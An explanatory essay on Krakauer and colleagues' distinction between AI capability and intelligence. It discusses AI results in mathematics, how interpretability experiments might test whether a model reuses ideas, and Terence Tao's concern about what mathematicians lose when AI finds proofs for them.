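Krakauer and colleagues distinguish capability from intelligence, and think people confuse the two when they say, as they often do, that a model has become more intelligent after a sudden advance. They define a capability as success at some task, and intelligence as the ability to solve a broad range of problems quickly and economically by reusing a few compact ideas. Their example of such an idea is the inverse-square law, which physicists apply to gravity, electric charge and sound. A pocket calculator contains efficient methods for many functions but can't draw an analogy between them or turn one into something new, so it has capabilities but no intelligence.

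On this view, human intelligence does "more with less". In 2025, Krakauer and colleagues judged that language models had at best shown emergent capability, and that their intelligence remained unproven. A jump in a test score can't settle whether a model is intelligent, because the score doesn't measure how many ideas or how much effort the model needed.

Mathematics is a fair test because the calculator comparison itself contrasts a gifted mathematician with a vast collection of calculators. The groundbreaking AI results that Pachocki's essay mentions clearly count against that comparison. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that models only retrieve stored answers, and no pocket calculator produces anything like them.

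A model's results may not show whether it is doing more with less. Krakauer and colleagues observe that any problem an elegant method can solve can also be solved by brute force. A model could find a proof through one good analogy or after a million failed attempts, and the finished proof might look the same. To tell the difference, researchers would have to examine how the model found it. They could count the attempts, or disable the internal features that the model uses in one branch of mathematics and check whether its work in another gets worse. If it did, that would be evidence that the model reuses the same ideas.

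Efficiency may also not belong in the definition of intelligence. A system that solved every open problem in mathematics using enormous resources might not count as intelligent under this definition, but it would still be a mistake to predict that it would fail at the next problem. Capability is the more useful notion for forecasting what AI can do.

Krakauer and colleagues offer another test, based on a study in which monkeys and humans learned associations between symbols. Both could learn through trial and error to form a certain pattern of activity in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, but humans could also form it within minutes after someone explained the task in words. According to Krakauer and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language model.

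The contrast may be smaller than it seems. A prompt can immediately change how a model behaves without altering its parameters. For example, users got more accurate arithmetic by asking models to work step by step. Examples in a prompt also activate attention heads that represent the task. A direct comparison is missing. Researchers would need to train one copy of a model on a task, explain the task to another copy in a sentence, and check whether the same internal pattern appears in both.

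A separate concern is what people gain from AI's success in mathematics. In an interview quoted by Crooked Timber, the mathematician Terence Tao compared AI tools to a helicopter that takes people straight to their destination, so they miss the benefits of the journey. His comparison is about human learning and doesn't show that the tools lack intelligence. Mathematicians can still learn from a finished proof why the theorem is true, but not how the model was able to find the proof, because that explanation lies in the network and its training.
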